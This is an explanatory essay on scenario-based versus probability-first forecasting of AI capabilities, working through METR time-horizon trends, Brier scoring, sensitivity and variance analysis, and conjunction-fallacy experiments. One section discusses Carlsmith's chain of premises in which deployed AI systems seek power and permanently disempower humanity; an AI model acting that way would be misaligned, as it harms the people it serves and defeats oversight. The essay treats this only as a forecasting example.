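# Scenario-based and probability-first methods for forecasting AI capabilities

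## What the two methods are and what counts as a better forecast

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and how that will affect work, security and government. Ministries, companies and research groups use these forecasts to decide what to regulate, where to spend and what to prepare for. Forecasters use two broad methods.

In a *probability-first method*, the forecaster directly estimates the probability of a precisely worded outcome. She starts from a trend or a base rate, which is how often such an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. She then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the present case, pools her estimate with other people's, and revises it as news arrives. In a *scenario-first method*, the forecaster starts by writing down the assumptions on which the outcome depends. She uses them to build a few scenarios, each describing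 one possible course of events. She then checks how much the answer changes when an assumption changes, and only after that assigns likelihoods.

### One question taken through both

At the end of January 2026, two hypothetical forecasters receive the question "Will an AI system complete half of week-long software tasks by the end of 2028?"

The probability-first forecaster looks for a trend, and the obvious one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a suite of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. Suppose the best model available has a horizon of five hours (a round number for the example). A 40-hour week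 is eight times as long, so reaching it takes three doublings, or 393 days. On this trend, the horizon would reach 40 hours in late February 2027, 22 months before the deadline. For the answer to be "no", each doubling would have to take more than about 356 days.

Then she adjusts. The trend depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite. METR's previous suite had given a doubling time of 165 days, and the new one cut the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% while raising GPT-5's by 55%. Later that year, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,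 though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to models that improved across the easier range may overestimate how fast time horizons will grow beyond it.

With such doubts in mind, she settles on 90%. Four colleagues give 75%, 85%, 95% and 95%, and the group takes the median, which is also 90%. Working forecasters describe a similar routine. Chris Adams, interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, sets a baseline from historical time series, then adjusts it for current drivers, such as official climate outlooks.

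The scenario-first forecaster starts with two assumptions behind the trend. He asks whether AI systems will speed up AI research and whether the methods that work on hour-long tasks will also work on week-long ones. He halves the doubling time if AI doubles the pace of research, and triples it if long tasks prove harder. Apart from METR's 131 days, the figures below are invented for illustration.

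| AI speeds up AI research? | Long tasks harder? | Days per doubling | Line crossed | Chance of "yes" by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 65 | August 2026 | 98% |
| No | No | 131 | February 2027 | 95% |
| Yes | Yes | 196 | September 2027 | 85% |
| No | Yes | 393 | April 2029 | 30% |

Each figure in the last column is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome given that some condition holds. When he varies the assumptions (*sensitivity analysis*), only the bottom row misses the deadline, and only if long tasks slow the doublings by a factor of more than about 2.7. Finally, he weights the four rows by how likely he thinks each one is. With weights of 25%, 30%, 25% and 20%, the weighted average is about 80%.

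The question seems to have been settled already. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that, on METR's new figures, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks of about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that is the usual 50% horizon, the answer on METR's tasks was "yes" two years early. The top row of the table comes closest to this result, and its assumption about research also has some support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises a separate METR investigation which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. This does not favour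 the scenario-first forecaster, because his overall 80% was further from the outcome than his colleague's 90%.

Not everyone would accept the "yes". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work than on METR's benchmark, and that the gap is growing. METR's own update partly supports his argument. It included an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

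The question's wording is at fault here, and it needed fixing before either forecaster's method did. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Half of week-long software tasks" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose tasks, and who judges the results.

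### Three practices that share a name

People use "scenario" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Planners often use "scenarios" to mean a set of alternatives without likelihoods, so that they can test a plan against each one. A RAND report on Chinese grand strategy, which Scoblic and Tetlock discuss, set out four Chinas for 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, treats scenarios more formally, as combinations of values for a list of parameters such as the time left until transformative AI or the difficulty of making it safe. The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Hua and Belfield, studying EU competition law under different AI futures, had 486 possible scenarios, so they examined most of the parameters one at a time. This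 is manageable but misses how the parameters interact. For example, a short timeline might be welcome if safety turns out to be easy, but disastrous if it does not. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computational method to extract four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the predictive accuracy of these scenarios is limited by that of the experts.

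A scenario can also be a single detailed storyline. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which follows one path from present systems to superhuman ones. A storyline shows how one development might lead to the next, and critics can check any dates and quantities it contains, as Naam does. It does not by itself give the probability that events will follow that path.

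The table above is an example of the remaining practice, a weighted set of conditional forecasts. A forecaster who carries a scenario-first method through to the end produces a set like this. Of the three practices, it is the only one whose output can be compared directly with a probability-first forecast.

### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning began in nuclear strategy. After the Second World War, analysts at RAND, a research organisation set up by the US Air Force, tried to calculate a nuclear strategy with the statistical methods that had improved wartime tactics. Their first model's solution was a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers, carrying no bombs, to swamp Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, concluded that planners would have to invent cases where history had no comparable ones. Scoblic and Tetlock quote him as saying that scenarios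 supply "ersatz experience".

Kahn's approach reached business through the oil company Shell. From 1967, Shell's planners used studies of alternative futures up to the year 2000 from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded (Polytechnique Insights, *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*). Pierre Wack, who ran a trial at Shell's French company, describes the early failures in *Scenarios* (1985). One attempt combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's oil policy, into a grid of four futures, but managers could not use it. A later set of four for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but managers could not use that either.

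Wack came to regard such grids as a preliminary step. He thought the useful work was separating what was uncertain from what was already settled but had not yet happened. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream several days later nearly certain. Shell's planners applied this reasoning to oil producers' reserves and interests and came to expect a sellers' market, and management was ready for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. The episode is the standard success story for scenarios, but it is weak evidence about forecasting because it covers one company and one crisis, and because planning in Shell's style, according to a retrospective in Harvard Business Review (2013), "has never really been about predicting the future".

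The modern probability-first method owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over some 20 years he collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, and found most of them only slightly better than chance. Events they called certain happened 80% of the time. Tetlock then entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. He recruited numerate, open-minded volunteers, trained them in probability and put them in teams. According to Tetlock and Scoblic, the best of them, the *superforecasters*, scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

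People have argued over which method suits AI since at least 2014, when Vipul Naik favoured scenarios in *Claim: Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting*. He was reviewing forecasting methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Informed people then put human-level AI anywhere from a few decades to a few thousand years away. Naik thought that asking experts for a date amid such disagreement produced false precision, whereas asking for a scenario would at least force them to think about how the relevant factors fit together. He also observed that fields from energy to climate rely more on scenarios the further ahead they look. He conceded that experts can fall into a "make-believe world" of their own, and he still wanted people to record near-term numerical forecasts. One reader asked why forecasters wouldn't use both methods.

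Convergence Analysis reached roughly this conclusion in 2024. It argued against relying on probabilities alone because many questions about AI catastrophe have no clear reference class. There are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity survives. It made the modest claim that scenarios help planners compare strategies and find the right questions to forecast.

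### Accuracy and the other standards

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the forecast probability for each possible outcome, subtracting 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, squaring the differences and adding them up. The score for a series of forecasts is the average. For a yes/no question with forecast f for "yes", this comes to

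2(f − E)²

where E is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90% scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the event happens, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. The 80% forecast from the example scores 0.08 or 1.28. Many later writers count only the "yes" half, which gives a scale from 0 to 1 and halves every figure.

The score is useful because exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who believes an event has a 90% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. If she says 100% instead, her expected score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, which is worse. The same is true of any number other than the one she believes.

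A forecaster's score can be judged against the score from always forecasting the base rate. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell rainy days from dry ones would have done best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. Forecasts about AI have done worse than that. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for yes/no questions about AI on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from many people. That is equivalent to 0.41 on Brier's full scale, where answering 50% to every question scores 0.50.

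*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained only half the times the forecaster said 80% or more. Such a forecaster has some skill but should give less extreme probabilities. A forecaster with no skill can still be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

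Usefulness for decisions is a separate standard, and Brier noted the complaint that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that both probabilities and scenarios can fall short of this standard. A government that knows the probability of Vladimir Putin leaving office within two years still doesn't know what his departure would mean. If it has four scenarios for China, ranging from triumph to implosion, it can't act on them without knowing which is most likely.

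Lastly, a method can be useful for locating disagreement. Suppose that one forecaster says 90% and another 50%. If both fill in the table above, they may find that they agree on every conditional chance and differ only over whether long tasks are harder. That question is then a *crux*, meaning that its answer would bring their forecasts closer together, and they can look for evidence on it. Pooling their forecasts into a single estimate of 70% would have hidden the crux. But finding a crux does not make either forecast more accurate, and a method may do well by one standard and badly by another.

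### Why long-range AI questions are hard to score

The most obvious obstacle to scoring long-range forecasts is how long they take to come due. Tetlock's early research included a few forecasts over 50 and 100 years, the last of which come due in 2097. Even for shorter ranges, there is less evidence than people often assume. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters approach random guessing at three to five years. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), from Tetlock's own group, more cautiously reports that accuracy in his early study fell at longer ranges, but that the study had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile.

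AI makes forecasts harder to judge because the measuring instruments change while the forecast is running, as METR's did twice in 2026. Outcomes are also correlated. Fifty questions about AI in 2030 may all depend on whether one trend holds, so a forecaster who gets 45 of them right may have been right only about that trend. Scenario-first forecasts are harder still to judge because at most one row of the table can come true, so nobody can check the conditional forecasts in the other rows.

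A partial remedy is to score nearer events. Scoblic and Tetlock propose clusters of short-range questions whose answers indicate which scenario is emerging. For a scenario in which China triumphs, one question was whether growth would exceed 10% in 2023. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint RAND and Metaculus project by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns this into a routine. Experts break scenarios down into drivers and observable signals, forecasters put probabilities on the signals, and the team revises the scenarios when a result surprises it. The short-range questions can be scored within a year or two, but it remains a matter of judgment whether the signals point to the right scenario until the distant date arrives.

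## What probability theory says scenarios can and cannot add

The scenario-first forecaster got his weighted average of 80% from the *law of total probability*. For an outcome Y and a set of scenarios S, the law is

P(Y) = Σ P(Y|S) P(S)

where P(S) is a scenario's weight, P(Y|S) is the conditional forecast for that scenario, and Σ means adding up over all the scenarios.

The law requires the scenarios to exclude one another, or the sum will count some futures twice. "Fast AI progress" and "strict regulation" fail this test because both could happen together. The scenarios must also cover every case between them, so that their weights add up to 1.

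### A worked example

This example uses three scenarios for AI progress and an outcome that depends on it, such as AI systems doing most paid programming work by a given date. The numbers are invented.

| Progress | Weight | Chance of the outcome | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to 0.395, so the forecast is 39.5%. Suppose the forecaster drops the slow scenario because it is dull to write up. She rescales the other two weights to 0.29 and 0.71 so they add up to 1, and the result rises to 54%. That is the probability of the outcome if progress is not slow, rather than its overall probability.

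The law of total probability holds for any consistent set of beliefs, so it adds no information about AI. It helps a forecaster only if she judges the parts better than the whole. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of an expert whose first guess for an outcome is 10%. The expert then estimates the chance of a related event, and the chance of the outcome with and without it, and these estimates combine to 13%. The difference shows that the expert's estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

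Some evidence favors estimates built up from conditional probabilities over direct ones. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments in which graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions. The built-up estimates were more accurate, and more stable when students repeated the questionnaire. The paper explains that combining several judgments averages out random errors and makes extreme answers less common. But asking several colleagues also averages out random errors, and general-knowledge questions are very different from questions about future AI.

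Splitting a question can also make an estimate noisier. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives the random error of a combined estimate from the characteristics of its components. Suppose a forecaster splits a question on a condition that she thinks is 50% likely. She estimates the condition's probability and makes two conditional forecasts, and these three judgments have independent random errors, each with the same variance as the error in a direct estimate. If d is the gap between the two conditional forecasts, the variance of the combined error is roughly ½ + d² times that of the direct estimate. Splitting on a condition that makes little difference to the outcome therefore roughly halves the variance, because the errors in the two conditional forecasts partly cancel. But the error in the condition's probability is multiplied by the gap, so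 splitting increases the variance once the gap exceeds about 0.7. The conditions that best explain a forecast are therefore not always the ones that make it more accurate. This calculation leaves out the systematic errors that people also make when they imagine scenarios.

### Finding the assumption that matters

An *uncertainty analysis* measures how uncertain a prediction is, while a *sensitivity analysis* traces that uncertainty to particular assumptions. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) argues that modellers often confuse the two, and that many do sensitivity analysis badly because they change only one assumption at a time.

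In a *one-at-a-time* analysis, the modeller sets every input to its most plausible value, then moves each one up and down in turn while holding the others fixed. This can understate how much an input matters, as the earlier table on week-long tasks shows. Its baseline row, in which METR's trend continues, has a 95% chance of "yes". If AI speeds up AI research and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 98%. If long tasks are harder and nothing else changes, it falls to 30%. The speed-up adds only 3 percentage points to the baseline, but if long tasks are harder, it raises the chance from 30% to 85%.

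This is an *interaction*, meaning that changing two assumptions together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Adding the separate effects, +3 and −65 points, would put the remaining row at 33%, but it is 85%.

A *variance-based* analysis moves all the inputs together and works out how much of the variation in the answer each one accounts for. The basic measure for an input X is

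Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the model's answer and E[Y|X] is its average when X has a given value. Saltelli and colleagues interpret the ratio as the expected fraction by which the variance would shrink if the modeller could fix X. If we weight the four rows equally for simplicity, the average chance of "yes" is 77%. It is 91.5% across the two rows with a research speed-up and 62.5% across the two without, and that difference accounts for 28% of the variance.

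| Assumption | Effect when changed alone | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | +3 points | 28% |
| Long tasks are harder | −65 points | 50% |
| Interaction of the two | not measured | 22% |

Analysis that changes one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* shows this by treating each combination of three inputs as a point in a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills 0.25% of the space.

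Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep changing one input at a time. Changing many inputs at once often makes a model crash. Modellers are comfortable near their baseline, and a change in the answer is easy to interpret when only one input has changed. A full analysis may also produce a range of answers so wide that the client does not want to see it, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges until the result looks better.

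Variance-based analysis needs a probability for each value of each input, but a scenario-first forecaster is supposed to test assumptions before assigning any likelihoods. Equal weights, as in the table above, don't resolve this conflict, because they assume that all four rows are equally likely. Without weights, the forecaster can find out which assumptions could change the answer, but not which ones account for most of the uncertainty.

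### Spread between scenarios and within them

The variance-based measure comes from the *law of total variance*:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|S]) + E[Var(Y|S)]

The first term is the variance between the scenarios' average forecasts. The second is the variance within each scenario, averaged over all of them. In the example with fast, medium and slow progress, the outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The total variance is 0.239, of which 0.087 lies between scenarios and 0.152 within them. Knowing which scenario will occur would therefore still leave, on average, 64% of the variance.

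This limits how much the three scenarios can improve accuracy. On Brier's full scale, a well-calibrated forecast of 39.5% has an expected score of 2 × 0.239, or 0.48. If the forecaster could learn which scenario held, her expected score would improve to 2 × 0.152, or 0.30. She can get any of that improvement only from evidence about which scenario is coming, not from writing the scenarios down.

For a quantity such as a price or a date, leaving out scenarios also makes the forecast range too narrow. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) illustrates this with oil prices. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under each of 12 scenarios. Under the "reference" scenario, which they described as a plausible median case, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel,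 with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

Draper then weighted all 12 scenarios, which the forum had not done. He gave the reference scenario 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. He also added an allowance for the error that would remain even if both the scenario and the model were right. The total variance was 895, with 354 from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from the remaining error. People who relied on the reference scenario had seen only the disagreement between models. The 90% range widened to $20 to $92.

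Draper argues that decision-makers with this forecast would have hedged much more, and that all the information for it existed in 1980. But the actual price of $13 was still below his 1st percentile of $14. More than three-quarters of the variance between scenarios came from two of them, in which OPEC's production suddenly dropped and the price averaged $82 or $121. Draper writes that one of the neglected scenarios was rather like what happened, yet the lowest average price in any of the 12 was $29. Weighting all 12 scenarios represented the uncertainty better, but most of the added spread was toward prices that were too high.

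Climate researchers do a similar calculation. *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart* (2020) takes temperature projections from 20 models under six scenarios and divides their variance into natural variability, differences between models and differences between scenarios. The formulas weight every scenario equally, so adding a seventh, extreme scenario would increase the share of variance attributed to scenarios, even if nobody thought the new one likely.

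Analysts can also divide a variance correctly in more than one way. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, show that the total variance for a given statistical model stays the same, but the parts depend on which assumptions the analyst separates out and in what order. A claim such as "scenarios account for 40% of the uncertainty" is therefore true only for a particular division.

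### When the assumptions are in dispute

Suppose two camps disagree about the weights in the three-scenario example. One gives fast progress a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.6, and both split the rest between medium and slow in the same proportion as before. The first camp's forecast is then 30% and the second's is 65%. Both camps would forecast 90% if they knew that progress would be fast and 27% if they knew that it would not, so they disagree only about how likely fast progress is. Averaging their forecasts gives 47%, which neither camp believes and which hides the source of their disagreement.

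Evidence may take some time to settle such a dispute. Suppose a signal appears that both camps agree had a 60% chance of appearing under fast progress, 30% under medium and 10% under slow. Each camp applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its weights by these chances and rescaling them to add up to 1. The first camp moves from 30% to 41% and the second from 65% to 79%. Both camps interpret the evidence the same way and move in the same direction, but the gap between them grows from 35 points to 38. The gap falls below 30 points only after two more signals of the same strength.

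Forecasters can also agree on the weights but disagree about a conditional forecast. If one puts the outcome at 0.4 under medium progress and another puts it at 0.7, their overall forecasts are 39.5% and 54.5%. This gap equals their disagreement multiplied by the scenario's weight, so the same disagreement matters more in a likelier scenario. Disagreements can also cancel out. A third forecaster who gives fast, medium and slow progress weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and puts the outcome at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.025 in those scenarios, also arrives at 39.5%, though she shares none of the first forecaster's weights or conditional forecasts.

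Past data may not settle a disputed conditional forecast, especially one that extrapolates far beyond them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers had to judge how the rubber seals in its booster rockets would behave at 31°F. They had records from 23 flights, none launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six statistical models to these records. Five of them are almost indistinguishable over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown, but their average estimates of the chance of seal damage at 31°F range from 54% to 97%. Forecasters who extend an AI trend from hour-long tasks to month-long ones face the same problem.

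Sensitivity analysis can reveal disputes about weights and conditional forecasts, because the analyst can change any number in the model and see how much the answer changes. A disputed choice of scenarios is harder to reveal this way, because the analyst can't vary an assumption that was never written down. The shares in a variance-based analysis add up to 100% of the variance in the model, however much the model leaves out. When Dustin and Clarke repeated the Challenger analysis with 24 models instead of six, the variance rose from 0.047 to 0.116, and the share due to the choice of model rose from 29% to 87%. Nothing in the six-model analysis had indicated how much was missing, though the added models may not explain the whole increase, because Dustin and Clarke also used different approximations.

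*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) calls the difference between a model and the real system *structural uncertainty*. The paper observes that people tend to ignore this uncertainty because it is so hard to deal with, and run a few scenarios through the model instead. If the model lacks an important variable, all the scenarios lack it too.

A forecaster can't include every possibility. Draper points out that even for a sequence of ten yes/no results, describing every possible probability model takes more than 1,000 numbers, far more than ten results could determine. She can add a "none of these" scenario so that the weights allow for what her list leaves out, but the weight on that scenario is also a guess. If she gives it 10% in the worked example and has no idea what would happen under it, her answer could be anywhere from 36% to 46%.

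Forecasters have a better chance of finding a missing variable if they ask someone who sees the problem differently. Molly argues that people often disagree because they think in different basic concepts. One forecaster may treat questions about government competence in two different crises as practically the same, while another considers both essential. Molly suggests that each forecast the other's questions to find out whether they disagree about the probabilities, the importance of each question or the links between questions. Either may also find a crux missing from their own model.

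### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasts follow a single route to an outcome instead of comparing several futures. If the outcome requires steps A, B and C, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The best-known AI example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the risk by 2070 as a chain of six conditions: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, (2) people have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe versions are much harder to make than versions that seek power, (4) some deployed systems seek power with very damaging results, (5) this permanently disempowers humanity, and (6) the loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe.

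Critics say this approach tends to produce answers that are too low. One cause, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps pushes the final probability down. Someone who gives each of six steps 80% instead of 95%, merely because 95% sounds overconfident, lowers the result from 74% to 26%.

Correlation between the steps can have an even larger effect. Suppose that AI developers are either careless or careful, with equal probability. If they are careless, each of six steps towards a disaster has a 95% chance, and if they are careful, each has a 40% chance. The overall probability of each step is 67.5%, and multiplying six of these gives 9%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.4⁶, which is 37%. Multiplying requires each probability to take account of the steps before it. Once the first step has happened, carelessness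 looks more likely, and the second step has a 79% chance. By the sixth, the chance is 94%. To estimate that, a forecaster has to imagine that the first five steps have happened and ask what she would then believe, and it is easy to keep writing down something near 67.5% instead.

The remaining cause is that the outcome may not need all the steps. Carlsmith says that estimates based on his premises are lower bounds because catastrophes of the same kind could happen without every premise being true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took this point much further in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He agreed that the risk was at least 5%, the figure in an earlier version of Carlsmith's report, but considered that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, which requires six conditions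 to hold together, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions could cause catastrophe.

Ignoring correlation makes a chain of necessary steps look too unlikely and a list of separate dangers look too threatening. For example, if four dangers each have a 15% chance of occurring and are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 48%. If they have a common cause and always occur together, it is only 15%. Either side can also make its opponent's route look less likely by dividing it into more steps.

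Carlsmith replies that he tried to keep his probabilities consistent with one another and made a rough allowance for these biases, though he accepts that some may remain. He thinks numbers are still worth giving because they communicate his views better than "significant risk" would and make disagreement more productive. By the 2022 version, his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. It is hard to say how much of the criticism applies to forecasters in practice, because testing it would take many multi-step forecasts with known outcomes, and forecasts about AI catastrophe by 2070 won't supply those soon. Until then, a forecaster can estimate the outcome both directly and by steps, then merge or divide some steps to see whether the total changes, which would mean that at least one of her judgments is wrong.

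### Conditional and causal forecasts

The question "If governments pass an AI licensing law, how likely is a serious accident?" can mean two things. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an accident in futures where the law passes. A causal forecast gives the chance of an accident if someone intervenes to make the law pass, without changing anything that came before. An accident can be more likely in futures where the law passes even if the law itself makes one less likely.

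Suppose AI has a 30% chance of being dangerous and a 70% chance of being mild. A proposed law would reduce the risk of an accident in both cases. Governments are much more likely to act if AI is dangerous, so the law has an 80% chance of passing in that case and a 10% chance otherwise.

| AI turns out | Chance of an accident without the law | Chance of an accident with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60% | 40% |
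| Mild | 10% | 5% |

An accident happens in 32% of the futures where the law passes and 14% of those where it doesn't. The law looks harmful because it passes mostly when AI is dangerous. To find its effect, the forecaster keeps the chance of dangerous AI at 0.3 whether or not the law passes. The risk of an accident is then 25% without the law and about 16% with it.

Both pairs of numbers are correct. The conditional forecasts are the ones to use for the overall chance of an accident, and the law of total probability combines them into 20%. A minister deciding whether to support the legislation needs the causal forecasts, and would make a serious mistake if she used the conditional ones.

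Moving from conditional forecasts to causal ones requires a model of what causes what. Economists who forecast oil prices need one too. *Real-Time Analysis of Oil Price Risks Using Forecast Scenarios* explains that standard forecasts, which come from past statistical patterns or from futures prices, don't let users explore how the forecast would change under different supply and demand conditions. Its scenarios therefore come from structural models, which separate the forces that move the price. AI forecasters often disagree about this causal structure. Two forecasters may accept the same record of faster research and better models but disagree about which causes which.

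## Laboratory studies of how imagined scenarios change probability judgments

A scenario-first forecaster describes a future in detail and then judges how likely it is. This order can bias the forecast if describing a future changes how likely it seems. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested for this effect in students, doctors, professional forecasters and political experts. They have mostly found that people judge an event more likely after imagining it, reading a plausible cause for it or splitting it into parts.

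### Longer stories that seem likelier

The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, because whenever both happen, each one happens. People who judge the pair more probable than one of its members commit the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% of the students chose the second.

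The description sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, and the students seem to have judged probability by that resemblance. When the researchers removed the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. Professional knowledge did little to prevent the error. The researchers gave 103 doctors a similar test, using lists of symptoms that a patient might have. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom plus a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

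Adding a cause to a forecast can make it seem more likely, an effect like that of Linda's personality. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high. Two other questions, one put to 245 students, produced smaller differences in the same direction.

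| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil question had a smaller effect because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. The invasion of Poland was a possible cause that the other group was less likely to have in mind.

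Another experiment tested how the link between the two events affected the error. Students read about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. When asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, 58% chose the second. In another version, the second statement was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%, although a randomly chosen man was equally likely to be over 55 in both versions.

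Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that the first judgment raises the second. In the earlier example with fast, medium and slow AI progress, the outcome had a 90% chance given fast progress, but the chance of both was only 18%. A reader who has just followed a convincing account of fast progress is likely to think of a number closer to 90%.

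Some details raise a story's apparent probability more than others. In a problem about a smuggler under police investigation, half of the students judged it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he was a drug addict. When the murder had no stated motive, only 23% judged it more likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive has this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and does not immediately occur to the reader. Good writers of AI storylines look for details like this, such as a security breach that explains why a government takes over a laboratory. Adding these details makes a story more convincing even though it lowers the story's probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the same lesson in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist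 adds to a prediction.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of misreading by asking 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not. Each of the Istanbul forecasters saw only one version, so comparison with the long version can't have led them to misread the short one.

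But that design allows another defence of the forecasters. People asked only about a diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, and those who read about an invasion may have been right to raise their estimate. In that case the first group should have said at least 0.47%, since a break for any reason is at least as likely as a break with an invasion. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The fact that relations survived 1983 doesn't show it either, because both groups thought a break very unlikely.

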